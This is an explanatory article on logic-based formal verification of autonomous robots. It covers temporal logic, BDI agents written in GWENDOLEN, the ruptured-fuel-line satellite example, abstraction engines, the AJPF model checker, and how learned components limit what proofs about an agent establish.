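# Logic-based verification of autonomous robots: how their decisions are proved correct, and what happens when they reconfigure themselves

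## Autonomous robots and what it means to verify them

Logic-based verification of autonomous robots is a branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof to establish how a robot's software makes decisions. Researchers specify in formal logic what the software must always or never do. Automated tools then show that every possible run complies, or find a run that does not. Much of this work comes from Clare Dixon, Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and their colleagues, first at the University of Liverpool and later at the University of Manchester.

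One example in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) is a small satellite in low Earth orbit. It has thrusters along three axes, each with two fuel lines, and must take up a position in a formation with other satellites. On the way, a fuel line ruptures and loses pressure. Engineers on the ground may be unable to help, because the satellite circles the Earth in roughly 90 minutes and is within view of a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes as it passes overhead. A program on board therefore has to decide whether to switch the thruster to its other fuel line and carry on, or to abandon the manoeuvre.

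Fisher (2019), in *Verifiable Autonomy and Responsible Robotics*, divides a robot's trustworthiness into at least two parts: reliability, meaning that the robot works predictably, and "beneficiality", meaning that it is trying to help people and not to harm them. Engineers have long gathered evidence for reliability. They have less experience gathering evidence about what a machine is trying to do, and they can do so only if the program holds its aims and reasons in a form that people can inspect.

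### Where the decision is made

In their textbook *Verifiable Autonomous Systems*, Dennis and Fisher call a system autonomous when it makes decisions and acts without direct human intervention. They distinguish this from automatic and adaptive behaviour. An automatic system follows a script, so its designers have made the decisions in advance. An adaptive system changes its behaviour as conditions change, but it does so through continuous feedback, using an equation to turn sensor readings into adjusted motor commands.

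Dennis and Fisher give the example of a legged robot that walks in a straight line over tarmac, ice and sand. It adapts to the surface by taking smaller, slower steps on ice and lifting its legs higher on sand. They would call it autonomous only if it could also leave its line to examine an object of interest, a choice that comes from a goal rather than from the surface it walks on.

The ruptured fuel line shows how small the difference between automatic and autonomous systems can be. A device that swapped valves whenever the pressure fell below a threshold would be automatic. The satellite's program is autonomous, though perhaps only just, because it has a position to reach, a record of which line each thruster is using and more than one possible response. Dennis and Fisher concede that the distinction is often difficult to draw, particularly if the definition must not depend on how the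 system works inside.

Autonomy also comes in degrees. The textbook reproduces a scale called PACT, common in aerospace. At level 0 the human does everything but the actual operation, and at levels 1 and 2 the system only offers advice. At level 4 the system chooses an action and performs it either once the human approves or unless the human objects. At level 5 it acts and, at most, informs the human. A satellite out of sight of its ground stations has to work at level 5 until it next passes over one.

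### Requirements, verification and validation

A requirement is a statement of what a system must do or must never do. Dennis and colleagues describe a robot that searches for a person buried in the rubble of a collapsed building, which they divide into a grid of squares. The robot should not leave too early, which means that if it believes that it can leave, then either it believes that it has found the person or it believes that the area is empty. A belief here is an entry in the program's store of information about the robot's surroundings, and it may be incomplete or wrong.

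Verification checks that a system meets its stated requirements, while validation checks that it meets the real need behind them. Dixon's 2020 talk, *Verifying Autonomous Robots*, expresses these as two questions: are we building the system right, and are we building the right system? The search robot could be proved to meet its requirement and still fail validation, because proof cannot correct a requirement that omits what the rescuers wanted. For example, if two people are under the rubble, a robot that leaves after finding the first meets its requirement but leaves the second behind.

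Engineers can verify a system by running it on a test site or in simulation and comparing its behavior with the requirements. Formal verification uses mathematics to check whether the system meets them. Engineers state a requirement in logic and describe the system just as precisely. The analysis then either shows that the system satisfies the requirement or produces an execution that violates it.

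### Statements about time

Ordinary propositional logic has symbols for "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (⇒). It cannot express that a statement is true now and false later, and a robot's situation changes all the time. Temporal logic adds operators for this. In the version for which Dixon and Fisher developed their proof methods, time is a sequence of separate moments with a beginning and no end. *Clausal Temporal Resolution*, by Fisher, Dixon and Peim, defines □A ("always A") as true at a given moment if A is true at that moment and at every later one. It defines ◇A ("eventually A") as true if A is true at that moment or at some later one. Either operator can be defined from the other using negation, because "A is not always true" (¬□A) is equivalent to "A is eventually false" (◇¬A).

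With B for "the searching robot believes that", the rule against leaving early becomes:

□(B can_leave ⇒ (B found ∨ B area_empty))

The □ at the front does necessary work. Without it the formula would concern only the first moment, before the search has begun.

This is a safety property, a statement that something bad never happens. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens. Dennis and colleagues give an example about a robot that finds a trapped human. Once a □ in front extends it to the whole mission, it reads:

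□(B found_human ⇒ ◇(B is_free ∨ I make_free))

Whenever the robot believes it has found a trapped human, it eventually either believes the human is free or intends to free them. In these programs, an intention (written I) is a goal for which the program has already selected a plan.

A breach of a safety property happens at a definite moment, so a recording of the robot's run up to that moment is enough to prove it. No finite recording can prove a breach of a liveness property, because the robot might still form the intention after the recording ends. Adding a deadline removes this difficulty, since an observer can tell when a limit such as "within ten seconds" has been missed. Dixon also counts requirements with such time limits as liveness requirements.

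### Deductive proof and model checking

In a deductive proof, the engineer describes the system as a formula, S, and uses fixed rules of inference to show that S implies the requirement. Suppose that a valve is shut at the start, and that whenever it is shut at one moment it is still shut at the next. An axiom of temporal logic, □(A ⇒ ○A) ⇒ (A ⇒ □A), where ○ means "at the next moment", then gives □shut, which means that the valve stays shut for ever. The proof covers an unlimited future without listing the states the system might pass through. Computer programs often add to S the assumption that the requirement is false, then search for a contradiction. If they find one, the requirement must follow from S. Fisher and colleagues built a method of this kind, called resolution, by translating every temporal formula into a few simple types of clause, to which a program can repeatedly apply the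 same inference steps. The hard part was handling induction, as in the valve example, which arises from the way □ and ○ interact and required a special rule. In general, deductive theorem proving can give stronger and more general results than model checking, but it tends to take a long time and to need highly skilled users, as Dennis and colleagues acknowledge.

Model checking starts from a model that a computer can execute, made up of a finite set of states and the possible steps between them. The engineer supplies the model and a requirement, and a program called a model checker checks every execution the model allows against that requirement. Dixon describes the technique as fully automatic. The program reports either that the requirement holds or that it has found a counterexample, which is a run that violates it. The engineer can follow the counterexample step by step to the fault,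 which may lie in the system, the model or the requirement itself. Each independent yes-or-no fact in a model doubles the number of possible states, so twenty such facts allow more than a million, and the engineer has to leave out detail to keep the search manageable. Fisher and colleagues said they worked on direct proof partly because many systems of interest have very large or even infinite state spaces. The later work on robots nevertheless relies mainly on model checking and uses deduction to combine the results.

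### Checking the reasons for a decision

Proving □¬bad for the satellite as a whole, where "bad" stands for some disaster in the physical world, would require a model containing the fuel system, the orbit, the sensors and whatever else might affect them. Dennis and colleagues consider exhaustive verification of an autonomous system together with its environment impossible. They also object, more practically, that a detailed model of the world is full of assumptions, buried so deeply that users, and sometimes the modellers themselves, may not know what the proof depends on.

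Their alternative is to check a narrower property. They replace □¬bad with □B¬bad, which means that the deciding program always believes that nothing bad is the case. Likewise, they replace ◇good with ◇B good. The analysis includes the outside world only as information that reaches the program, and the model checker tries the possible combinations of that information regardless of how likely they are. The central idea is to check that the program makes its decisions for the right reasons, without trying to predict everything that may happen in the world. Fisher similarly told a workshop that the proof covers what the system tries to do and why, but not what it actually does.

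Suppose the satellite's pressure sensor fails and reports a rupture that never happened, and the program switches fuel lines unnecessarily. The switch is an error given the actual state of the satellite, but it is the correct decision given the information available to the program, so a proof about the program's choices still holds. How far to rely on the sensor is a separate question that needs its own evidence. Dennis and colleagues compare the program with the human operator it replaces, asking whether it would make the same decision as a person given the same readings.

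A program that ignored its pressure readings would still satisfy □B¬bad, because it would never believe that anything was wrong. A useful specification therefore has to connect beliefs to incoming information and to the actions that follow, for instance by requiring that a report of a broken thruster eventually leads to a change of line or an abort. The approach also requires a program with explicit beliefs and goals, which many robot controllers lack. Dennis and Fisher say that engineers used to ask what a system does and when, but with autonomous systems they must also ask why it chooses to do it.

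### From temporal logic to three robotics projects

Temporal logic began as a study of tense in natural language, and computer scientists later adopted it to specify programs that run continuously and interact with one another. Fisher published an early account of temporal resolution in 1991, and Dixon worked out the search algorithms that its special rule requires. *Clausal Temporal Resolution*, which they wrote with Martin Peim in 1999, gave the full proof that the method is complete, meaning that it will find a contradiction in any set of clauses that contains one.

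In the 2000s Fisher's group turned to agents, programs that decide for themselves what to do. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, supported the project *Model Checking Agent Programming Languages* from 2006 to 2009, according to the University of Liverpool's *Projects* page. Researchers at the time wrote agents in several competing languages. According to UKRI's record of the project, the team planned to build a common Java layer beneath these languages, so that one extended Java model checker could verify programs written in any of them. The project produced an open-source framework for this. A further project, *Engineering Autonomous Space Software*, ran from 2008 to 2012. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) proposed using proofs about an agent's choices as evidence for certification, with search and rescue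 robots, satellites and unmanned aircraft as sample applications.

EPSRC then funded three projects that overlapped in time and shared many people. *Reconfigurable Autonomy* (2012 to 2016) brought Liverpool together with the University of Sheffield and the Surrey Space Centre. In the project's 2014 paper, also titled *Reconfigurable Autonomy*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues ask whether engineers can build one common "autonomy architecture" and configure it for different autonomous systems. They expected such a core to be more reliable than a collection of one-off designs, because engineers would analyse and refine it over several uses. They also asked whether a system could change its configuration while running, for example after losing a thruster or receiving a better controller. The University of Liverpool's *Reconfigurable Autonomy* page lists six objectives, including a library of interfaces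 to different sensors and control systems, formal analysis of the core's reliability, and demonstrations on real autonomous systems. The project started from the architecture used in the space software project.

*Trustworthy Robotic Assistants* (2013 to 2016) was a project on robots that work close to people. Dixon observes that designers had until then kept robots safe partly by limiting them: a welding robot stays within a fixed area, and a robot vacuum cleaner can do very little. A robot that hands over tools or fetches drinks has neither safeguard, and people may also distrust it for reasons other than physical safety, such as failing to remind someone to take their medicine. The University of Liverpool's *Making robots more trustworthy* (2013) gave the project's total budget as £1.2 million; UKRI lists an award of £378,892 under the project's name, running from March 2013 to September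 2016. Fisher and Dixon led the Liverpool team, which worked on formal verification. The Bristol Robotics Laboratory worked on simulation-based testing, and the University of Hertfordshire ran experiments with users. The University of Bristol's *New £1.2 million research project to make robots more trustworthy* names Kerstin Eder as principal investigator at the Bristol laboratory. According to the launch announcements from Liverpool and Bristol, the project would investigate both whether a robot's moves are safe and whether it "knowingly or deliberately makes unsafe moves".

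*Verifiable Autonomy* ran from 2014 to 2018 according to Fisher's own list, though the University of Liverpool's *Robotics and Autonomous Systems Group* page gives 2019 as the end date. Fisher led it with Sandor Veres of Sheffield, a control engineer, and Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. According to the University of Liverpool project page, the project aimed to extend existing checks on agent programs to properties involving probability and real time, and to find out which ethical or legal requirements people would want to verify. UWE Bristol's *Verifiable Autonomy* page describes the Bristol contribution as building robots that can behave ethically. The project also aimed to develop reliable ways for a system to learn new skills, plans and possibly goals, and to adapt the verification techniques to cope with such learning. Liverpool's Autonomy and Verification Lab moved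 to Manchester in 2020, according to its old website.

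## A robot whose decisions are made by a rational agent

Dennis, Fisher and their colleagues verify robots whose decisions are made by a rational agent, a program that chooses what the robot should do next based on explicit beliefs and goals, which are the reasons for its choice. Conventional control software works out how to move the motors or fire the thrusters.

### Why engineers separate decisions from control

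A feedback controller uses a mathematical model to estimate a machine's state and continually corrects its commands. This works well when a satellite's thruster has to push slightly harder or softer. If a fuel line ruptures, no small correction will restore the pressure, so the satellite has to close some valves and open others. As a machine has to make more of these abrupt choices, more of its software consists of logic rather than equations.

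A hybrid automaton describes a system's discrete changes of state and its continuous behaviour in one model. Like any automaton, it has a set of states and transitions between them, but each state also has its own equations. Flow conditions describe how quantities such as speed and pressure change while the system is in that state. Invariant conditions must stay true there, and if one fails, the system has to move to another state. Jump conditions set the values with which the next state begins. For example, an engineer might give a satellite one state for flight on its first fuel line, with the invariant that fuel pressure stays above some minimum. A rupture in the line would break the invariant and force a transition.

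Each fact that a decision depends on multiplies the number of states. The satellite has three thrusters, each on one of two fuel lines and either working or broken, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. Engineers can divide the model into several automata that run side by side, but Dennis and colleagues point out that this does not easily divide the work of checking it. For each state, the model checker calculates a region containing every value that the changing quantities can reach there. That region depends on the values the system had when it entered the state, which depend on the previous state. If the satellite returns to a state at a different speed, the tool may have to calculate a new region, so one state in the automaton can become many in the analysis. For the same reason, engineers cannot easily check the decision-making states alone, and they may have to analyse the whole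 system again after changing one rule.

Complicated logic adds more states. An algorithm is guaranteed to decide whether a property holds only for restricted classes of hybrid automata. Engineers most often use linear ones, in which every condition is a list of linear inequalities joined by "and". A rule such as "switch lines if the thruster is broken and repairable, or abort if it is broken and the second line is already in use" does not fit that form, so engineers have to write it as a sequence of transitions, even though the program makes a single decision.

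Many hybrid-automaton models leave out the decision logic and allow any available option at each choice. This keeps the model manageable, but the checker may report dangers that the real decision program would have ruled out. KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, accepts richer logical conditions, but Dennis and colleagues find its programming language too low-level for complex decisions. They also object that a hybrid automaton describes the physical world together with the software, so a programmer cannot simply install it on the robot. Engineers therefore verify a model but run a different program.

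Hybrid automata are still suitable for questions about motion, such as whether a car will stop in time. Dennis and colleagues describe their method as complementary to that analysis, since it examines the decisions and leaves out the continuous control. It is useful when the control system is already trustworthy and the difficulty is in choosing what to do.

### From a pressure reading to a belief

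In *Declarative Abstractions for Agent Based Hybrid Control Systems* (2010), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues proposed an architecture for satellites that separates the rational agent from the control software. It has four parts, called engines. The physical engine contains the sensors and the feedback controllers that fire the thrusters. The continuous engine performs numerical calculations, such as planning a path. The reasoning engine is the rational agent. The abstraction engine connects the agent to the other two engines, turning their numbers into statements for the agent and the agent's decisions into control commands.

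The agent needs this go-between because its plans refer to discrete facts ("the thruster is broken") while the control system works with measurements ("fuel pressure is 65.3"). Sensors also tend to deliver data faster than an agent can reason about it.

Suppose a fuel line feeding the x thruster ruptures. The physical engine regularly reports the pressure in the thruster's two incoming fuel lines and at its outlet, along with its current and voltage. If the outlet pressure has fallen below 1 and the thruster is not already recorded as broken, a rule in the abstraction engine adds broken(x) to Σ, a set of shared beliefs that the agent can read. Another rule removes broken(x) if the pressure rises above 1 again. The agent receives only the fact that the x thruster is broken, not the pressure or voltage.

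Whoever picks the threshold therefore makes part of the decision. In this code, a single reading below 1 is enough, and a proof about the agent cannot show that 1 is the right threshold.

The narrow connection helps with verifying the agent, because information from outside reaches it only through the shared beliefs and messages from other agents. Engineers can therefore read the abstraction engine's code and list the percepts, the discrete pieces of information that may arrive. For the satellite, Dennis and colleagues found four kinds: that it is close to a position, that a thruster is broken, which fuel line a thruster is using, and that a plan for reaching a position is available.

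### How the agent chooses what to do

The satellite's agent follows the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which derives from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of people as planners. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) describes BDI reasoning as a repeating cycle. The agent first takes in percepts and revises its beliefs to keep them consistent. It then uses its beliefs and current intentions to generate desires, which are states of the world it could try to bring about. These desires may conflict with one another. The agent discards any that its beliefs make unachievable. The rest become intentions, which must not conflict, and each comes with a plan whose actions the agent carries out before it looks at the world again.

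Programming languages implement this cycle in different ways. Dennis and her colleagues wrote the satellite's agent in a variant of GWENDOLEN, a BDI language in which the programmer supplies the plans in advance. Every plan has the form

`trigger : guard ← body`

The trigger is an event, usually a new belief or a new goal. The guard lists conditions on the agent's beliefs, and sometimes its goals, that must hold before the agent can use the plan. The body lists what the agent then does, such as changing its beliefs, adopting or dropping goals, and requesting actions from other parts of the robot. In the notation, +b means that the agent has gained belief b, +!g means that it has gained goal g, and ∼B means that it does not believe something.

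One of the satellite's plans reads:

`+broken(X) : {B repairable(X, with(Y)), ∼B aborted(thruster_failure), ∼B fixed(X)} ← perf(Y)`

In English, the rule is that the agent requests action Y when it comes to believe that thruster X is broken, provided it believes that Y would repair X and does not believe that it has already aborted because of a thruster failure or already fixed X. The capital letters are variables, which the language's interpreter fills in by searching the agent's beliefs. Here, X becomes the x thruster. To find Y, the interpreter uses a separate rule, under which a thruster can be repaired by changing its fuel line if the thruster is currently on line 1.

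In GWENDOLEN, a condition marked ∼B holds when the agent can neither find the belief in question nor derive it from its other beliefs. The plan above therefore runs whenever the agent has no record of an abort, even if nobody has confirmed that the manoeuvre is still going ahead.

Three other plans have the same trigger. If the agent cannot derive any repair, it aborts. It also aborts if it has fixed the thruster once and then receives a new report that the thruster is broken. If it has already aborted because of a thruster failure, it only deletes its belief that the thruster is fixed. An engineer can read the guards to see why the satellite changed lines instead of aborting.

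The satellite also has a goal of holding its place in the formation. This is an achieve goal, which stays in force until the agent believes it has reached the state described. If a thruster breaks on the way, the agent's plan for that goal is to wait until the thruster works again. The agent then chooses a plan based on its current beliefs. Programmers state what matters to each decision and the agent's cycle combines these pieces, so they do not have to write out what the satellite should do in each of its many configurations. GWENDOLEN also has perform goals, which disappear once the agent has run a plan for them, with no check that the plan worked.

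### From a decision to a valve

The request to change lines goes back to the abstraction engine, which has its own plan for carrying it out. The engine calls the control function that sets the x thruster's valves, passing it the settings "off", "on" and "on". It changes the record of which line the thruster is using from line 1 to line 2, discards the old pressure reading, waits for the change to take effect, and removes broken(x) from the shared beliefs.

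The engine removes the belief broken(x) because it has waited, without first checking a new reading, so the agent may briefly believe that a dead thruster works. If the pressure is still low, the next report restores broken(x). The thruster is now on line 2, so the agent can no longer derive a repair. It drops the goal of holding position, reports the failure to the satellite that leads the formation, and switches off the thrusters.

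Changing a valve doesn't involve the continuous engine, but moving the satellite into position does. The agent requests a plan for reaching a location, such as the middle of a line. The abstraction engine turns this request into a calculation using the current coordinates of the satellite and those of the target. The continuous engine calculates a path and returns its name. The agent passes the name to the physical engine without examining the path, then waits until it believes the satellite is close to its target. A proof about the agent therefore doesn't show that the path is safe to fly, because that depends on the continuous engine's algorithm.

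Dennis and colleagues first ran this software in simulation, where they added a "gremlin", an extra agent that broke hardware at chosen moments. They also ran it on physical model satellites in a laboratory, first at Southampton and later at Sheffield, and pushed the models off course by hand to see how the system responded.

### Connecting agents to working robots

*Agent-based Autonomous Systems and Abstraction Engines* (Dennis, Aitken and colleagues, 2016) describes what happened when the group built other machines this way: a robot arm, a simulated convoy of cars and a LEGO rover for schoolchildren.

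The arm sorts objects on a tray, as a robot might when recycling rubbish or handling nuclear waste. It runs on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used framework in which separate programs exchange messages over named channels called topics. A vision program identifies the objects and publishes their types and locations on one topic. The abstraction engine subscribes to that topic and passes only the types to the agent. The agent decides that plant matter should go to compost, paper to recycling and bricks to landfill. The abstraction engine adds the locations back to these instructions and publishes them on a second topic, which the arm's control system reads. The control system also publishes what it is doing, and the agent waits for the arm to finish each instruction before sending the next.

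ROS makes such an agent fairly easy to add, since the vision and control programs only need to use the same messages. However, the robot also depends on the abstraction engine to supply the locations of objects. The agent's information includes the fact that there is a brick on the tray but not where it is, so if the engine attached the wrong location to a correct decision, the arm could pick up the wrong object even though the agent's reasoning was correct.

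The convoy ran in a racing-car simulator, with control software in MATLAB. A person drives the leading car, and the cars behind follow automatically. They can drive close together while the leader's wireless messages warn them of braking, but need a longer gap when they rely on distance sensors alone. Each agent handles the messages for joining and leaving the convoy and chooses between the two distance controllers. If communication fails, the agent switches to the controller that keeps the longer gap. Dennis and colleagues were moving the system to four-wheeled outdoor robots when they wrote the paper.

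Children wrote simple rules for how the LEGO rover should react to an obstacle or a path, but in the original design the robot sometimes responded more slowly than its Bluetooth connection could explain. The team traced the delay to the abstraction engine, which was itself a BDI agent and used logical reasoning to match plans to every sensor reading. In a second version, they replaced it with an ordinary Java program that compares readings with thresholds. Teachers and demonstrators reported a better experience, although the paper gives no timings.

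None of the three machines had needed a separate continuous engine. The physical engine, which the first design treated as a single unit, had turned out to be several programs with their own inputs and outputs. The 2016 paper therefore replaces both with channels and describes the whole system at any moment as

⟨Δ, Π, A, R, Σ, Γ⟩

Δ is a set of input channels, Π a set of output channels, A the abstraction engine and R the reasoning engine. Σ is again the set of shared beliefs, and Γ is the set of commands that the agent has issued and the abstraction engine has not yet read. Formal rules define how each step changes these six parts. When R issues a command γ, the system adds γ to Γ. When A reads γ, the system removes it from Γ, and A can then publish one or more instructions on a channel in Π. For the rover, "turn right" becomes two instructions, one to run the right wheel backwards and one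 to run the left wheel forwards. Under these rules only A reads the input channels and writes to the output channels, so an analyst can study R separately and still trace how it influences the robot.

The three machines show that programmers can attach such agents to quite different hardware and software, but they are weaker evidence of how much of a robot's perception fits the scheme. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their abstraction engines relied almost entirely on thresholds, and they hoped to add tools that recognise complex events in streams of data. A threshold can easily detect low fuel pressure, but it is hard to see what threshold would detect that a person is about to step into the robot's path.

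### Answering questions about a decision

An agent that has reasons for its choices could also report those reasons. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a design for this with the nuclear industry in mind, where both the workers who use a robot and the regulator who permits it have to trust its decisions.

Their design pairs a BDI agent with a component called the Explainer. Together they form the Central Executive, which receives everything the robot's sensors and other components produce. To avoid delays, components may also exchange data directly, as long as the Central Executive receives a copy at the same time. The Explainer stores the raw readings, the beliefs the agent formed from them, and the plan each event triggered. The agent can therefore still work from a few discrete beliefs without the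 system losing the detail behind them, whereas the satellite's abstraction engine kept that detail away from the agent.

The paper's example is a wheeled rover that patrols a store of low-level radioactive waste, measures radiation at a series of waypoints and keeps a set distance from the drums. On its way from waypoint A to waypoint B, it detects an obstacle and goes to C instead. If an operator asks why it chose C over B, the Explainer searches the record and gives two reasons: the sensors reported an obstacle on the way to B, and the rover must not collide with obstacles. It might add a camera image so the operator can judge whether the obstacle was real.

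An inspector might also ask about something the rover has not done, such as why it cannot go to waypoint X, which is too close to a drum. The Explainer has the agent evaluate the instruction without carrying it out, then reports the condition that blocks the plan. Inspectors could ask such questions in simulation, before anyone connects the agent to a machine. Programmers would first have to modify the agent's reasoning cycle so that the Explainer could start it on demand and find out which condition failed.

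Such a dry run covers one instruction in one situation, so a correct answer about waypoint X does not show that the rover would refuse every other dangerous waypoint. A proof about the agent can cover every combination of beliefs in its model, and Luckcuck and colleagues recommend BDI agents partly because existing tools can verify them. The dry run adds an answer about a particular event, in terms that a user without training in logic can follow.

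Luckcuck and colleagues leave the design's implementation to future work, so it is not yet known how well it would serve operators. Earlier tools for questioning BDI agents were developed from work on debugging and may suit programmers better than nuclear workers. Luckcuck and colleagues cite two small user studies, with 30 and 38 participants, which found that people often prefer explanations that mention the robot's goal. The researchers in the larger study suggested that these explanations may have scored well simply because they were longer and more detailed.

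### Robots that learn what to do

All of this assumes that somebody can write a robot's decisions down as plans. Much current work in AI instead uses examples to train a large model to choose actions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers increasingly use language models in robotic assistants, a category in which it includes voice assistants and programming tools as well as factory robots and self-driving cars. *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (Sangchai, Boonpun and colleagues, 2025) describes large action models, which extend language models to the whole sequence from perception through reasoning to action. It reports that language models brought unprecedented capability but reduced control and explainability, and that large action models have the same problems with reliability.

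A robot's reasons are hard to verify when a neural network turns a camera image and a spoken request directly into movements, because the network contains no explicit list of beliefs and no plan with a guard. A formula such as □B¬bad then has nothing to refer to. If a second model were trained to describe the network's reasons, a proof about that description would not be a proof about the network that moves the arm. Developers still have good reason to choose learned models, since a robot in a home or on a street will meet situations for which no programmer wrote a plan.

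Dennis, Fisher and their colleagues limit what a robot's learned components do. In *Verifiable Self-Aware Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis and Fisher (2020) argue for building a system from modules and having a symbolic agent make the key decisions. Luckcuck and colleagues likewise confine machine learning to narrow functions such as classifying camera images. A small agent supervises the learned components. It uses their output as percepts or chooses which of them is in control, much as the convoy agent chooses between two distance controllers. Engineers can verify the agent even if they cannot verify the networks, because the analysis allows for any combination of percepts, including mistaken ones.

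This preserves the proof but does not guarantee that the robot will behave safely. If a network classifies a person as a shadow, the agent may do exactly what its plans require and still drive into someone. An agent can also supervise only what its beliefs describe. The agent for the sorting arm knows the type of each object but not its location, so it could not reject a dangerous movement by a learned arm controller. Its designers could give it more information, but that would require more percepts and a larger analysis. A supervisor that rejects an action must also have a safe alternative. The satellite can shut off its thrusters and drift for a while, but a car in a convoy cannot simply stop controlling itself. The more the robot relies on learned components for its competence, the less a proof about the agent establishes about how the robot will behave.

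Agiollo and Omicini say in their survey that dozens of frameworks joining machine learning to BDI agents appear every year. They worry about what Ricci and colleagues call eliminativism, the tendency to drop beliefs, goals and intentions as unnecessary once a learned model produces good behaviour. Their six research questions cover which parts of the agent use learning, how the agents represent beliefs and intentions, how researchers train the models, and whether working software exists, but not whether anyone has proved how the resulting agent behaves.

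Whether earlier proofs about an agent still apply depends on which part of it uses learning. A learned classifier that supplies beliefs leaves the plans unchanged, so the proofs still apply as long as the classifier produces only percepts that they considered. A learned component that selects plans takes over the decision itself. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes NatBDI, which takes this second approach. It keeps the BDI cycle but writes beliefs and guards as ordinary sentences, and uses a trained language model to test whether the beliefs imply the guard. People can read and change such plans easily, and a change may need less retraining. But the guard no longer has a fixed logical meaning, so to prove that the agent never selects the wrong plan, engineers would have to establish the language model's output for every sentence that might arise.

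*Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) describes a robot that makes more of its decisions with explicit symbols. A "cognitive agent" controls the robot and consults a language model, which translates between ordinary language and the agent's symbols and supplies general knowledge. The agent checks each reply against its own knowledge of the current situation. This should catch replies that contradict that knowledge, but not errors on subjects its knowledge doesn't cover. When the researchers wrote the paper, they had done little to connect the language model to this agent, although they had tested related combinations elsewhere.

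Sangchai and colleagues went further by experimenting on a real robot. Their system combined trained perception models with a logic-based core and expressed its intended actions in the Planning Domain Definition Language, a standard notation for actions and their conditions. A person can inspect this code before the robot acts, and the researchers report that this inspection reduced "action hallucinations", in which a model proposes actions that make no sense in the situation. They call this step verification, but it depends on the person's attention and covers only the plans that person reads, whereas a model checker examines every choice the agent's program could make. A satellite with a ruptured fuel line and no ground station in view may not have time for human inspection.

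## Model checking the program that decides

Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) checks every choice a GWENDOLEN agent could make, before anyone installs the agent on a robot. *Model Checking Agent Programming Languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2012) presents it as the first comprehensive system for verifying programs written in BDI languages. AJPF is a program model checker, so it runs the agent's own code along every possible path. An ordinary model checker needs a separate model of the program, which somebody has to write and keep consistent with the code. As Luckcuck and colleagues point out, the checking is off-line, so it does not slow the robot down.

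### Running the agent along every path

AJPF extends Java PathFinder (JPF), a model checker for Java programs. A Java program normally runs on a virtual machine, which carries out its instructions. JPF uses a special virtual machine that stores a backtrack point wherever the program could continue in more than one way, for example when it makes a random choice or when either of two agents could act next. The machine follows one branch to the end, then returns to the stored point and follows the next. *Model Checking AORTA* (2015), which applies AJPF to agents that belong to organisations, describes a scheduler that keeps a list of active agents so that the checker can branch on each of them in turn.

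GWENDOLEN is not Java, so AJPF needs an interpreter written in Java to run it. The Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL) is a library of Java classes for beliefs, goals, plans and intentions that programmers can use to build interpreters for BDI languages. The GWENDOLEN interpreter runs the agent's code on JPF's virtual machine, so a proof covers the code as this interpreter executes it. Dennis and colleagues did not try to prove that their interpreters follow the languages' formal definitions exactly. Engineers who check a program in an AIL interpreter and then run it on the robot in a faster one are trusting the two to agree, much as a C programmer trusts two compilers to agree.

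A robot's program may run forever, so the search needs a way to stop. JPF compares each new state with those it has already visited, and backtracks when it finds a match. This works only if equivalent states look the same to JPF. A counter of reasoning cycles would make every state look new, so programmers mark such fields for JPF to ignore. They also group instructions into atomic sections, inside which JPF stores no backtrack points.

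To save more time, AJPF generally checks a property only when the agent finishes a reasoning cycle. It can therefore miss a belief that the agent gains and loses within one cycle.

### Searching for a run that breaks the rule

AJPF checks a property by looking for a run on which the property is false. It negates the property and turns the result into a Büchi automaton, a machine that reads a run one state at a time. The automaton has its own states, some of which are marked as accepting. It accepts an infinite run if it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often while reading that run.

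For example, the search robot's rule against leaving early is □(B can_leave ⇒ (B found ∨ B area_empty)). Its negation is:

◇(B can_leave ∧ ¬B found ∧ ¬B area_empty)

The automaton for this formula needs two states and accepts exactly those runs that break the rule. It stays in the first state until the robot believes that it can leave, but believes neither that it has found the person nor that the area is empty. It then moves to the second state, which is accepting, and stays there for the rest of the run.

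The rule □(B found_human ⇒ ◇(B is_free ∨ I make_free)) is a liveness property, so no single moment in a run establishes a violation. The automaton for its negation again has two states. It can move to the accepting state when the robot believes it has found a human, but can stay there only while the robot neither believes the human is free nor intends to free them. A run violates the rule if the automaton can stay in that state forever.

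A model checker can detect such a run because the program has a finite number of states. If the program returns to an earlier state while the automaton is still in its accepting state, the program could repeat the same loop forever. A violation of a liveness property is therefore a path that leads to a loop.

AJPF searches the program and the automaton together as a single product automaton. Each state of the product pairs one program state with one automaton state, and a step is possible only if both the program and the automaton can take it. A program with 500 states and an automaton with two give at most 1,000 pairs. AJPF builds the product as it searches, so it can find a violation before building all of it. If it finds an accepted run, it returns that run as a counterexample. If it searches the whole product without finding one, the program satisfies the property.

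In *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, Dennis, Fisher and Webster explain how AJPF divides this work between two virtual machines. The agent runs on JPF's virtual machine, which is slow. On the ordinary machine beneath it, a listener records the numbered states, the steps between them, and which of the property's basic statements, such as "the robot believes the area is empty", are true in each state. The result is a Kripke structure, a graph whose states are labelled with the statements true in them. AJPF searches this graph instead of the full contents of the Java program's memory.

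### The language of properties

AJPF's property language adds five operators to temporal logic. In each, f is a single statement with no unbound variables, such as at(0,1).

| Formula | True when |
|---|---|
| B f | f is one of the agent's beliefs or follows from them |
| G f | the agent has a goal to make f true |
| I f | the agent has the goal f and has selected a plan that can achieve it |
| A f | the last action that changed the environment was f, and this agent took it |
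| P(f) | f is perceptible in the environment, whether or not the agent has noticed it |

When a system contains several agents, a subscript shows which agent each belief, goal, intention or action belongs to. Engineers can combine these formulas with "not", "or" and the temporal operator "until", which can also express "eventually", since ◇p means the same as "true until p". The language leaves out ○ ("at the next moment"), partly because it is not always clear what counts as the next step of a BDI program.

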